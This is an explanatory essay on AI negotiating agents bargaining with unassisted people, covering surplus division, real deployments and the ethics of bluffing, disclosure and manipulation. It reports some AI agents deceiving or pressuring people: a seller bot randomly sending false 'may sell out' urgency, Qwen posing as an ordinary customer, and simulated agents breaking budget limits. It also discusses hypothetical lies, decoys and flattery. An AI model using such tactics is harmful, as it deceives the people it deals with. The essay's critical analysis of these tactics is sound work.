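# Hard bargaining and the exploitation of cognitive biases when AI agents negotiate with people

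## How a negotiation divides money, and where AI agents face people

Negotiation is how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. In ordinary life the main term is usually money, such as the price of a used car or the rent on a flat. People have long had others, such as estate agents and lawyers, bargain for them, and in the past few years companies have begun to offer software that does this. An *AI negotiator* is an AI agent that makes and answers offers on someone's behalf. Its *principal* is the person or firm it represents and takes instructions from. The *counterparty* is the person on the other side, who is *unassisted* if negotiating without an AI agent, a lawyer or any other adviser.

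### A used car

Suppose a man wants to buy a used car from its owner. He has an AI negotiator write to her, and she answers the messages herself, without anyone advising her. She would accept no less than $8,000, and he would pay no more than $10,000. These are their *reservation prices*, the worst prices they would accept rather than walk away.

Reservation prices depend largely on *outside options*, meaning what each party gets if there is no deal. Suppose a dealer has offered the owner $8,000, and an equally good car is for sale across town for $10,000. If the dealer raised the offer to $8,800, the owner would no longer accept less than that, even though the car hadn't changed. An owner with a bill due on Friday and no dealer nearby may have a reservation price far below $8,000.

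The prices from $8,000 to $10,000 are the *bargaining zone*, the range of prices that both sides would accept rather than walk away. The *surplus* is the total gain from the deal, here $2,000. At a price p, the owner gains p − 8,000 and the buyer gains 10,000 − p, which add up to $2,000 at any price in the zone. The midpoint, $9,000, gives each of them $1,000. A price of $8,500 gives the buyer $1,500 and the owner $500.

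Neither side knows the other's limit, so they have to bargain over the price. If the owner knew that the buyer would go to $10,000, she would probably not settle for $8,500. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) built this secrecy into a simulation with AI agents on both sides. They gave the seller's agent a wholesale cost and the buyer's agent a budget, and told both to keep these figures secret in most circumstances. But these limits were only instructions, and some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets while some sellers' agents sold below cost.

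The standard economic account of where in the zone the price will land comes from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, in which two players take turns making offers and delay reduces the value of a deal to both. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) summarises the model as predicting that players with full information agree at once and that their relative patience decides the split. The paper's experiment uses a three-round version, and its numbers can be applied to the car sale. The AI agent makes the first offer, the owner may reject it and make a counteroffer, and the agent may reject that and make a last offer. If the owner refuses the last offer, there is no deal. Each round of delay reduces a gain to 60 per cent of its previous value for the buyer and to 40 per cent for the owner, who is less patient.

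The solution starts from the last round and works backwards. In the last round the owner gets nothing by refusing, so the agent can claim almost all of the $2,000 surplus. One round earlier, that future $2,000 is worth $1,200 to the buyer, so the owner has to offer him $1,200 and can keep $800. In the first round, $800 that she must wait for is worth only $320 to her. The agent therefore opens at $8,320, she does best to accept, and the buyer gets $1,680 of the surplus. The lopsided split involves no lying or pressure and comes entirely from the buyer's greater patience and his agent's making the first and last offers.

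Real people do not bargain quite like this. Fu and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth, in which people rejected offers and countered them in ways that suggested they cared about fairness as well as money. The car's owner also lacks the full information that the model assumes. But the calculation shows that a very unequal price is not by itself evidence of a trick.

### Enlarging the surplus and claiming it

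Once two people are going to trade, every extra dollar on the price moves a dollar from the buyer to the seller. Haggling over the price is *claiming* a share of the surplus. Other terms of the deal can *enlarge* the surplus. Suppose keeping the car for two more weeks would be worth $300 to the owner, and waiting would cost the buyer $100. A late handover then raises the surplus from $2,000 to $2,200. At a price of $8,800, each of them would gain $1,100, which is more than either would gain at the original midpoint.

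An AI negotiator that asked about her plans and spotted this trade would have helped the owner. It would still have $2,200 to divide with her, and finding the trade doesn't oblige it to divide the money evenly. Negotiators like to describe their work as "win-win", which is usually true in the weak sense that both sides do better than they would with no deal, but one side may gain much more than the other.

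Claiming can also destroy surplus. If the agent refuses to go above $8,200 and the annoyed owner sells to the dealer instead, the whole $2,000 is lost. The simulation by Zhu and colleagues shows this trade-off. Among the models acting as sellers, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 did fairly well on both measures and ended with about 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit. The simulation used models from 2025 or earlier and involved no people, but a tough agent facing a person runs the same risk of losing the deal.

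### Cognitive bias

A *cognitive bias* is a systematic way in which human judgment departs from what the person's own evidence and aims support. Random errors about a car's value give the other side nothing to plan around, but a bias pushes many people the same way in the same circumstances, so a negotiator who knows of it can create those circumstances. The owner may have read a dozen listings for similar cars at around $9,500, then receive an opening offer of $6,000 and start to see $8,500 as generous. She learned a little about this buyer from the offer and almost nothing about the market, but it still changed what she saw as a good price. Psychologists call this pull of a first number *anchoring*. An owner who had never looked at a listing might also accept $8,500, but that would be ignorance rather than bias, and her choice could be sensible given the little she knew. Unusual priorities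 aren't biases either. If she takes $300 less to be rid of the car before the weekend, and a free weekend is worth that much to her, she has made no mistake by her own standards.

### Who faces these agents today

The car sale is a made-up example, but AI agents already deal with people over prices in several markets, though how much they actually bargain varies a lot.

In one arrangement, a firm's agent bargains with consumers. In August 2024 the British online fashion retailer ASOS introduced a haggling chatbot named Nibble for stock from the River Island brand, according to Mintel's *Asos introduces AI chatbot for shoppers to haggle prices* (2024). A secret shopper for RTIH, a retail technology site, tried the bot in an ASOS clearance sale where everything cost £5. It countered low bids with mild sarcasm and would not go below about £3.10, and five items came to £16.92 before shipping.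 In a later sale the biggest discount was around 20 per cent, whatever the shopper typed. Customers experience the firm's reservation price as a floor that they cannot talk the bot below and that the firm can raise between sales.

Eve Sleep, a mattress company, used the same bot. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate*, describes a London engineer who asked to buy a £940 mattress for £500, was refused, and eventually paid £870. Nibble had more than 200 merchants at the time and took 2 per cent of each sale. One of its founders said the bot appeals to merchants because they can give different buyers different discounts instead of a blanket one. The bot thus helps a shop estimate each customer's reservation price. For customers who would not have bought at full price, the discount creates a surplus, while for the others it only determines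 how much of the surplus the shop gives up.

It is unclear whether ASOS still runs the bot. Fu and colleagues listed it among real-world uses in April 2026, but relied on a 2024 article. Nibble, the company behind the bot, is still in business. In *How BT Sourced Built a Procurement Garage*, the notes to a podcast it produces, Nibble describes itself as a service for corporate purchasing teams that has handled more than two million negotiations.

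Private sellers have had agents too. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system that their employer, Alibaba, had tried out with thousands of individual sellers on Xianyu, its second-hand marketplace in China. The system's stated goal is to sell at the highest possible price. One component reads the buyer's latest offer out of the chat, including offers phrased as "20% off". A second picks a move, such as a counteroffer or a refusal, after trying to predict the buyer's next one. A third writes the message, drawing any new price from a range that depends on the buyer's last offer and the seller's bottom price. The system also picks a "language skill" at random for each message. Some of these are ordinary salesmanship, such as comparing the item with others on the market, but the list also includes an "emotional strategy" and creating urgency by warning that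 the item may soon sell out. Because the choice is random, the system can send that warning whether or not anyone else is interested.

It is unclear whether FishBargain still operates, but Xianyu has gone further. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技) reported in June 2026 that the marketplace was testing two free assistants with some of its users (*闲鱼内测两大AI助手“鱼买买”“鱼卖卖”，丁健的AI版图复现*). The seller's assistant suggests prices and answers buyers' common questions around the clock. The buyer's assistant can write to a seller to ask about repairs, accessories and how much room there is to haggle.

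Buyers' agents that negotiate with salespeople are the best-documented group as of late 2026. CarEdge, an American company, launched an agent in July 2025 that sets up its own email address and phone number and haggles with car dealers for a customer. Fortune's *This 30 year old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle* (2025) reports the company's own figures of more than 10,000 deployments and an average saving of over $1,000. The agent was still running in November 2026, when Kern (2026) interviewed CarEdge's chief executive, Zach Shefska, for *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*. Shefska argues that the agent makes up for a buyer's lack of experience, because a dealership negotiates every day and an ordinary buyer only occasionally. He has a product to sell, but his point about experience is hard to dispute. It does not apply to private sellers, who sell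 cars about as rarely as people buy them.

Small sellers in China already face such agents. Chen (陈, 2026) tested one for *“AI砍价”火了！有人砍价成功薅到赠品 也有商家叫苦不迭*, a report on the news site Zhejiang Online. In November 2026, Chen had Alibaba's assistant Qwen haggle over a robot vacuum cleaner priced at 3,099 yuan. Qwen wrote to the brand's official shop as if it were an ordinary customer ready to order that day. After about 25 minutes it had won some small perks but no price cut, and Chen got the same terms the next day by negotiating personally. Smaller independent shops gave way more easily. One took 9 yuan off an e-reader and added a free screen film after the assistant suggested, among other things, that the customer might order together with a friend. A pine nut seller told Chen that AI customers do not seem to know when to stop and keep sending long messages until they reach their target. He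 admitted that his own shop uses AI to reply, and thought it only fair that customers could use it too.

Many landlords use AI agents, but there is little evidence that these agents bargain. Domus' *In the United States, AI now manages millions of properties* (2024) describes bots that the company EliseAI supplies to large landlords, which are convincing enough that some people turn up at the leasing office and ask for Elise. Multi-Housing News' *AI—and Renter Choice—Are Reshaping the Leasing Agent’s Job* reports that an assistant named Quinn at the landlord Veris Residential handles enquiries and other contacts outside office hours, when roughly 60 per cent of them arrive. The property-software firm RealPage advertises an agent that answers questions, books tours and follows up with prospects. All this is closer to reception work than to negotiation. My AI Front Desk's *AI renewal negotiation*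 does advertise an agent that negotiates rent increases, lease terms and concessions with existing tenants, within limits that the landlord sets, but it is a sales page and gives little indication of how many tenants have dealt with such an agent.

The closest real case to the invented car sale involves a dealer's chatbot. Hughes (2026) reported in June, in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, that the chatbot had offered to buy back a car and that the dealer then withdrew the offer as too generous. The chatbot had offered the customer more of the surplus than the dealer wanted to give.

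Some markets have an agent on each side. *Project Deal*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which the company's models bought and sold employees' belongings for them for a week in December 2025, with $100 for each agent to spend. A weak agent can cost its principal money in such a market, but everyone there has an agent bargaining for them, unlike the owner of the used car.

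Suppose the AI negotiator buys her car for $8,500, which is $500 more than the dealer would have paid, and she agrees to the price freely. The agent may have reached that price by telling her truthfully about a similar car at $8,600, by making that car up, or by working out from her messages that she was short of money and repeatedly bringing it up. Some people would object even in the honest case, arguing that she was never a match for the software. What would make it acceptable or wrong for the agent to win $1,500 of the $2,000?

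## What counts as hard bargaining

*Hard bargaining* is pressing for the largest share of the surplus through offers, refusals, true claims and real alternatives. In the car sale, the agent can open at $8,100 although the buyer it represents would pay $10,000, and it can keep that limit secret. It can refuse to concede, repeating an offer of $8,500 while the owner comes down from $9,500. If a similar car really is for sale at $8,600, the agent can mention that, and it can walk away.

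These moves may be unpleasant to receive, but none of them takes away anything the owner already had. An offer gives her another option, and a true claim about another car gives her information about the market. If the agent walks away, she can still sell to the dealer for $8,000, so hard bargaining can push her down to that price but no lower. A low opening offer may also distort her judgment of what the car is worth, which is a separate objection from the offer being low.

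### Silence, bluffs and lies

Suppose the owner asks how high the buyer would go. The agent could stay silent about his limit by answering, "I don't discuss his budget, but the offer is $8,500." It could bluff about his limit by answering, "He can't go above $8,500", when he would go to $10,000. Or it could lie about the facts by saying, "The same model sold near you last week for $8,200", when there was no such sale. A half-truth can mislead her as badly as the invented sale. For example, "The same model has sold for $7,000" may be true of a car with a ruined engine.

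An AI agent's claim that its buyer "has another car lined up at $8,600" is harder to classify if there is no other car. Like a bluff, it suggests that the buyer's limit is low, but it also misleads the seller about what other sellers accept. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, distinguish facts that affect what a thing is worth to both parties from facts that affect only one party's willingness to settle. The buyer's limit is the second kind, but the price of a similar car affects the value of the seller's car, so inventing a similar car is a lie about the facts.

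Dees and Cramton find it puzzling that many people who condemn other lies in a negotiation accept bluffs. They imagine a woman selling her house who must soon start a job a thousand miles away. If she told a buyer that she was in no hurry, few people would call her unethical. Most people would if she said the house was in excellent condition while knowing it had a serious hidden plumbing fault. Yet both statements are lies, and if the buyer believes them, each may cost the buyer about the same amount.

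The definition of hard bargaining excludes bluffing because a bluff is a false claim. Bargainers routinely bluff anyway, and the two main defences of bluffing are based on what bargainers have agreed to and on the job of acting for someone else.

### The argument from consent

In "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the Harvard Business Review in 1968, Albert Carr compared business to poker. A player who bluffs a friend out of a good hand has done nothing wrong, and Carr thought the same of most bluffing in business. He called it "game strategy" in one of the passages collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*. Spelled out, the argument that grew from his essay has four premises:

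1. Bargaining has its own conventions, and one of them lets each side misstate its limit.
2. Everyone who bargains knows this convention.
3. Someone who knows the convention and bargains anyway consents to it.
4. People have no complaint about treatment they have consented to.

The owner therefore has no grounds to complain if the agent bluffs about the buyer's limit. The argument does not justify lies about the car or the market, because no comparable convention allows them.

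Dees and Cramton doubt that most bargaining resembles a game in the ways that matter morally. If two people invented a game of throwing knives from a tenth-floor window, its rules would not excuse hitting a pedestrian. Recreational games are innocent because the players can lose only a limited amount, know the rules, join and leave freely, and are fairly evenly matched. Haggling over a souvenir in a bazaar comes close to meeting these conditions. Buying a car or a house usually doesn't, because more money is at stake and most people put up with the bluffing rather than enjoy it.

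Sherwood (2021) attacks the third premise differently. In *A Lie Is a Lie*, he argues that lying is wrong unless other moral considerations outweigh that wrong, and that negotiators get no special exemption. On his view, real tacit consent could always be made explicit without spoiling anything. A diner who orders from a menu tacitly agrees to pay, and could just as well sign a form saying so. But if bargainers told each other "you may lie to me", their conversation would lose nearly all its content.

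Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, answers with a parlour game called Liar, Liar, in which players score points by telling convincing lies about their own lives. Players consent to the lies by joining, and the lies can still succeed, so consent to lies is possible. But Strudler doubts that bargainers give it. Someone desperate for a lift may get into a car with a man who sometimes drives drunk, without consenting to his being drunk that day. Likewise, a customer can agree to bargain with a car dealer, and even expect lies, without consenting to them.

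Strudler therefore replaces consent with *assumption of risk*. A person assumes a risk if she knowingly and voluntarily exposes herself to it and it is fair to impose it on her. His example is a puritan named Paolo, who joins a poker game after announcing that nobody may lie to him. Paolo has explicitly refused consent, but he still can't complain when someone bluffs, because he knew what the game was like and the others had no duty to change it for him.

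Strudler thinks bluffing about limits is usually fair because both sides face the same problem. Each needs some idea of the other's limit to know whether a deal is possible, but whoever reveals a limit first may suffer for it. Bluffs let them approach the truth gradually. He describes a taxi driver in Madrid who said that Strudler's ten or so boxes were far too many to carry. Strudler believed him, paid the fare so far and ended up renting a car. The driver, who had expected a counteroffer, left cursing. In Strudler's view, the driver was lying about the boxes but truthfully signalling that the trip would cost a lot extra.

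Dees and Cramton (1995), in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, had already replied to an earlier version of this defence. They argue that a false statement deceives nobody if the listener decodes it correctly, but that otherwise people overpay or walk away from deals that would have suited both of them, as Strudler and the driver did. They also report that students in negotiation exercises are often outraged to learn how far an opponent would have gone.

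Dees and Cramton do excuse some bluffing under what they call the *mutual trust principle*, which holds that it is unfair to demand honesty that puts someone at a disadvantage when they have no reason to trust the other side to be equally honest. Strangers can rarely trust each other about their limits, since nobody can check them. But Dees and Cramton still call such bluffing regrettable, meaning that the world would be better with less of it. In an earlier paper, *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation* (1993), they blamed this defensive reasoning for much of the deception in business and advised negotiators on how to build trust instead.

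### People who rarely negotiate

Strudler, like Dees and Cramton, limits whom a negotiator may bluff. Strudler argues that a naive bargainer who doesn't foresee such lies hasn't knowingly taken the risk of them. Dees and Cramton add that such people's naivety is a reason to trust them, so a negotiator can't justify bluffing them as self-protection.

Even if the car's owner has never sold a car before, she probably knows that buyers understate what they would pay, but recognising a particular bluff is harder. Even Strudler, who went on to write two papers defending bluffing, believed the taxi driver. The owner also has to guess what an AI agent is doing when it writes "He can't go above $8,500". She may read this as a setting in the software rather than a bargaining move, and there is no long-standing custom from which she could learn otherwise. The second premise of the consent argument is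 therefore weaker for her than for a car dealer.

The agent could warn the seller at the start that its statements about the buyer's budget may be untrue. She would then accept the risk knowingly, but she would also trust those statements less, so bluffing would help the buyer less. It might still help him somewhat, because even experienced poker players, who expect bluffs, sometimes fall for them.

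An AI agent may also have no need to bluff, since it could stay silent. Dees and Cramton defend a right to keep one's limit private. In their example, an academic who must live in a certain city because of her spouse's career need not tell the college that she would take the one suitable job there at much lower pay. They would extend this right from concealment to deception only as a last resort. Someone who usually talks freely about money may reveal something by suddenly refusing to answer, but an AI agent can refuse every time, whatever its principal's limit, so its refusal reveals nothing.

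A buyer who tells his software agent "up to $10,000" leaves a written record, but this may not make honesty about limits easier to enforce. Dees and Cramton considered a similar case, in which a client writes to his lawyer that he will settle for anything above $50,000. They thought it would be useless to make lawyers disclose such letters, because clients would put false limits in writing and convey the real ones privately. The car buyer could similarly give his agent a limit of $8,500 and raise it later. The agent could then truthfully say "I'm not authorised to go above $8,500" and mislead the owner as effectively as if it had lied.

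### The argument from the advocate's role

The other defence starts from the agent's job. Lawyers, business managers and other members of what *Ethics for Adversaries* (Applbaum 2000) calls the adversary professions typically claim that their roles permit acts that would otherwise be wrong. A negotiator could argue that people are better off if they can send someone to press their case, and that representatives can do this well only if they take their client's side and leave the other side's interests to the other side. A representative who follows the rules of the role would therefore be contributing to a good system, and so would have a moral permission that a private person lacks. On this argument, the agent may bluff the owner, and perhaps do worse, because it is acting for the buyer.

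Applbaum concludes that roles ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions" of this kind. If it would be wrong for the buyer to invent a rival car, he can't make it right by having an agent do it for him. The agent may take his side and need not look for the price that is fairest to both, but this freedom doesn't come from its role, because the buyer was already free to favour himself.

The owner has no advocate, so one advocate's partiality can't be defended on the grounds that the other side has an advocate too. In the preamble to its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, the American Bar Association says that when the opposing party "is well represented", a lawyer can be a zealous advocate and still assume that justice is being done. It also requires negotiators to maintain "honest dealings with others", even when they are seeking an advantage for a client.

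### The rules for American lawyers

The Model Rules bind lawyers in the states that adopt them. They don't apply to software or ordinary car buyers, but they are a useful model for AI negotiators because they govern people who bargain on behalf of others. In 1991, Dees and Cramton knew of no other professional code that explicitly dealt with deception about settlement terms.

Under Rule 4.1, as given in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Truthfulness in Statements to Others* (1985), a lawyer may not tell other people anything about the law or a material fact that she knows to be false. The rule also requires her to disclose a material fact when necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless the duty of confidentiality forbids disclosure. An official comment allows some bluffing, because under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", estimates of price or value and a party's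 intentions about an acceptable settlement are ordinarily not statements of material fact.

Dees and Cramton give an example of what the rule allows. An accident victim tells his lawyer to get as much as possible but says he will accept anything over $50,000. When the other side offers $65,000, the lawyer replies that she doubts he would settle for that and is hesitant to bring him anything under $75,000. The rule allows this, but she would break it if she exaggerated his injuries.

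In Formal Opinion 06-439, the ABA's ethics committee put statements about a party's willingness to compromise in the same category as price estimates. It contrasted these with a lawyer giving a false figure for something she knows will cost only $20 per employee, an example that appears in The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements* (2024). The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* rules out specific, verifiable false claims, including a claim to have evidence that doesn't exist. The agent's invented sale at $8,200 would be a false claim of this kind.

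*A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* objects that the comment never explains what the accepted conventions are, where a lawyer should look for them, or whether both sides must share them. This gap matters for unassisted people. Carr's defenders have to assume that everyone knows the rules of bargaining, and the comment relies on the same assumption without examining it.

Rule 4.3 gives some protection to people without a lawyer. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's *Dealing with Unrepresented Person* (1985), a lawyer may not state or imply to an unrepresented person that she is disinterested. If she knows or should know that the person misunderstands her role, she must make reasonable efforts to correct the misunderstanding. If the person's interests may conflict with her client's, the only legal advice she may give is to get a lawyer. She may still negotiate with the person, state her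 client's terms, draw up documents and explain her view of what those documents mean. The D.C. Bar's version of the comment adds that she must take great care not to exploit an inexperienced person's assumption that a lawyer's advice is neutral.

An AI negotiator that followed the same rule would tell the owner that it works for the buyer and that his interests are opposed to hers, though it could withhold his name. It would not offer to "help you both find a fair price" while trying to pay as little as possible. There is a real risk that people will misunderstand whose side a chatbot is on, because many know chatbots mainly as assistants that answer their own questions. Alibaba's assistant Qwen did not meet even that standard, because it pretended to be an ordinary customer when it haggled with shops, although it never posed as neutral.

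### A rare car

Suppose the agent recognises from the owner's photographs that her car is a rare version with a special engine. A specialist dealer would pay $38,000 for it, and it is worth $40,000 to the buyer. The owner thinks it is an ordinary model and is pleased with an offer of $9,000. Must the agent tell her that the car is rare?

At $9,000 the buyer gains $31,000. If the owner had known about the engine and the specialist, she would have refused anything below $38,000, leaving a surplus of $2,000 to divide. Hard bargaining could then have won the buyer at most that $2,000. The other $29,000 of his gain comes from her mistake.

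Knowing more than the other side is not always unfair. If the agent knew only that another dealer would pay $9,500 for an ordinary model, the owner could learn this with a few phone calls, and it would be odd to make the buyer do her research. For Dees and Cramton, the duty to disclose is strongest when a fact affects the value of the thing to both parties and only one party is in a position to know it. A homeowner who knows of a hidden termite infestation must disclose it. An antique dealer need not point out visible water damage on a chest, but may not deny it. Their closest example to the car is an art dealer who buys a dusty painting from a naive seller for $100, knowing that it is a Monet.

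It is debatable whether the engine is more like the termites or the water damage. The owner might identify the version by looking up the car's identification number, but she has no reason to suspect there is anything to find, so her ignorance doesn't look like carelessness.

There is a respectable argument for letting the buyer keep quiet. Dees and Cramton point out that people who spend time and money finding an opportunity may not recover what they spent if they have to reveal it, so fewer people would search. A collector who has studied these cars for years can appeal to this. The argument is weaker for an agent that notices the engine while pricing an ordinary purchase, because it has spent almost no time or money on the discovery.

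The lawyers' rules allow more silence. Under the comment on Rule 4.1, a lawyer has no general duty to inform an opposing party of relevant facts. An article from the State Bar of Arizona describes a lawyer who learns that her injured client won't need the future medical care that the other side expects to pay for. She may not lie about the costs, but according to the article, it is unclear whether she must correct the other side's mistake, though in that case the other side has a lawyer too.

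Even permissible silence would be hard to keep up. If the owner asked whether anything about the car was unusual, the agent could not say no. It also could not defend $9,000 by citing prices for the ordinary model, because that would be a misleading half-truth. It would have to make the offer and decline to explain it.

On balance, the agent should tell her, or at least advise her to have the version checked before she sells. It should ask the buyer's permission first, because it learned about the engine while working for him. If he refuses, it should not complete the purchase at $9,000. He could still tell her himself and ask for a discount as the finder. The duty would be weaker if he were the collector who had spent years searching, and there would probably be no duty if the seller were a car dealer, who ought to know her own stock.

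## What makes a tactic manipulative

*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or corrupting a person's reasoning. An AI negotiator can manipulate someone without lying, so a rule against false statements, like the one for American lawyers, would not stop it. Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation, such as guilt trips, but disagree about what the examples have in common. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys the rival accounts. Its author, Robert Noggle, has defended his own account since 1996.

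### Persuasion, coercion and deception

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, distinguishes honest persuasion, which gives people reasons they can consciously weigh, from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how people make judgments. When the agent tells the car's owner about a real car at $8,600, it is persuading her honestly, because she can look up the listing, compare the two cars and decide how much it matters.

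Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". It would be coercion if the agent threatened to report the owner for undeclared income unless she sold for $8,500. She would understand her situation, and might give in because every alternative was worse. Refusing to pay more than $8,500 neither interferes with her options in this way nor perverts how she decides.

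Deception means getting someone to believe something false. Inventing a sale at $8,200 is deception, and on most accounts it is manipulation too. But a man who sulks until his friend gives in has deceived nobody, since the friend already knew he was upset. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, warns that people disagree so much about what both words mean that they risk arguing about different things. The overlap matters little for an AI negotiator, because hard bargaining already excludes false claims and the difficult cases are tactics that involve no lie.

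### Four accounts of manipulation

One account defines manipulation as influence that *bypasses reason*. The clearest example would be a subliminal advertisement that makes cinemagoers buy a cola without ever thinking about it, but real subliminal messages do almost nothing, according to an analysis of many studies cited in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Few real tactics bypass reason so completely. A parent who gives in to nagging, for example, has usually thought about it a good deal. Broadening the definition to cover any influence other than rational argument would make dressing up for a job interview count as manipulation.

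Noggle's original account, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), treats manipulation as *trickery*. It compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Ideally, people attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. In this account, manipulating people means trying to move one of these levers away from the setting the manipulator thinks is right for them.

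This account handles irrelevant truths well. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off, and Jack reminds her of this to make her too anxious to resist him. An AI negotiator would do much the same if it offered to pay the car's owner today and then kept mentioning her overdue bill. She learns from the first mention that the money could arrive in time, but the later ones only make her anxious.

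Noggle uses the manipulator's own standard because he wants manipulation to parallel lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who vividly describes starving children and thinks sadness is the right response to their suffering is not manipulating anyone. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser isn't manipulating anyone either, even if the advertisement is objectionable on other grounds.

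Pressure is harder for the trickery account to explain. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, imagines a terrible cook who tells his wife that he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. He seems to be manipulating her, but he need not be trying to give her a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, therefore broadened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake. Pressure fits this broader account if people who yield to it act against their better judgment, which is a kind of mistake. Noggle concedes in his encyclopedia entry that it remains to be seen whether this explanation will convince people.

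Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is *hidden influence*, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their account works well for framing effects. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if told that 10 per cent die. Patients may never notice that the wording affected their choice.

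Many manipulators don't hide anything, though. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes there. She cancels her trip out of guilt, even though she can see what he is doing. A defender of the hidden-influence account can reply that she simply acted on a bad reason, knowing what it was. Klenk raises a further objection in *(Online) Manipulation*. A car salesman tries to sell a more expensive model by asking the buyer to imagine what his colleagues would think of it. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman has manipulated the buyer only if the buyer fails to see through him, although the salesman does the same thing in either case. Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this problem, but the father's open guilt trip still wouldn't count as manipulation.

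Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation in terms of *indifference*. On his definition, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons for doing so. He first called this carelessness, but explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that the word wrongly suggested laziness. A skilled manipulator may plan carefully and still not care whether the victim learns anything relevant.

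The indifference account suits software. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) describes a website owner who uses a tool that tests several designs and automatically adopts the one that sells most. The winning design may trick customers or wear them down, and this case is awkward for the trickery account because nobody intended that effect. An AI negotiator that learned from past conversations which messages led to low prices could pick up manipulative tactics in the same way.

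But the account is too broad to tell us which messages are manipulative. Suppose an agent trained only to get low prices tells the owner about the real car at $8,600, but would have sent her something irrelevant if that had worked better. By Klenk's definition it has manipulated her, even though a scrupulous negotiator would have given her the same true and useful information. Klenk can accept this result because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. His account is more useful as a warning about how developers build agents. An agent whose only goal is the price has no incentive to choose a good reason over a bad one that works as well.

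### Four questions to ask of a tactic

Barnhill has argued that, for many practical purposes, people don't need to agree on a definition of manipulation. They can pick out the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is objectionable. The four accounts suggest these questions:

1. Is the claim true and relevant to the decision?
2. Would the tactic still work if the counterparty knew of it?
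3. Does the tactic work by giving a reason or by exploiting an error?
4. Would the person endorse the influence on reflection?

Noggle judges beliefs by whether they are true and relevant. We can similarly ask whether an offer is genuine and whether it matters to the choice, even though an offer is not a claim.

The question of whether a tactic would still work if the other person knew about it comes from the hidden-influence account. It concerns knowledge of the tactic, not of every fact the buyer keeps private. The owner already knows that the buyer has a limit and isn't telling her what it is, and his silence still protects him. A bluff about the limit works only if she doesn't recognise it as a bluff.

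The view that manipulation bypasses reason and the view that it induces mistakes both turn on whether a tactic gives a person a reason or exploits an error. As with a cognitive bias, it must be an error by the person's own standards. The encyclopedia entry reports Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists were too quick to see manipulation behind the choices of people poorer than themselves.

The question about reflection is mainly meant to identify pressure, which people often notice and resent even as they give in to it. The question is about the influence, not the price. The owner may wish that nobody were selling a similar car for $8,600 and still agree that she was right to take that car into account.

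None of the four questions is about what the agent intended. Philosophers disagree about whether software has intentions, and Noggle thought even people's intentions were so hard to establish that he preferred to have everyone examine their own motives. Whoever applies the questions does need to know the circumstances, including what the counterparty has already said, because the wording of a message isn't enough to show whether it is manipulative. As Klenk points out, "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder.

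### Flattery

Suppose the agent writes to the owner, "You've looked after this car beautifully, and it's a pleasure to deal with someone so reasonable. Would you take $8,500?" The remark about the car may well be true. It is also relevant, although it weakens the buyer's case for a low price, because a well-kept car is worth more. Whether the owner is reasonable has no bearing on what the car is worth.

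Flattery may still work on people who recognize it. They can enjoy a compliment that they know is calculated, and the owner may feel awkward about holding out for $9,500 even if she sees why the agent praised her. The compliment's effect matters more than whether she sees through it. If it only keeps the exchange friendly, she has made no mistake and would probably welcome the courtesy on reflection. Shlomo Cohen would count even some of this social smoothing as manipulation, but he denies that manipulation is typically bad. If she takes $200 less to live up to the compliment, she has let something irrelevant affect the price, and she would probably resent the discount when she thought it over.

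The agent may therefore be polite, and may praise the car if it has grounds to. It shouldn't praise her character to make her feel rude for refusing. The boundary isn't sharp, and a single warm sentence isn't much cause for concern.

### A decoy offer

A *decoy* is an option added only to make another option look good. Suppose the agent offers the owner either $8,500 today or $8,900 in two weeks. The buyer would rather pay $8,500, so the agent adds an offer of $8,400 in three days. This is worse than $8,500 today in both price and timing, but compared with $8,900 in two weeks, it is worse only in price. The decoy is meant to make $8,500 today stand out as clearly better than one of the other offers.

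The agent has said nothing false, and the buyer would honour all three offers. But the new offer is irrelevant to her choice, since she has no reason to take it while $8,500 today is available, and it gives her no reason to prefer $8,500 today to $8,900 in two weeks. If it changes her mind, it does so through an error she would hardly endorse if someone pointed it out. If the agent admitted why the decoy was there, it might lose some of its effect, though perhaps not all. On balance, the tactic is manipulative even though the agent has been truthful about the offers.

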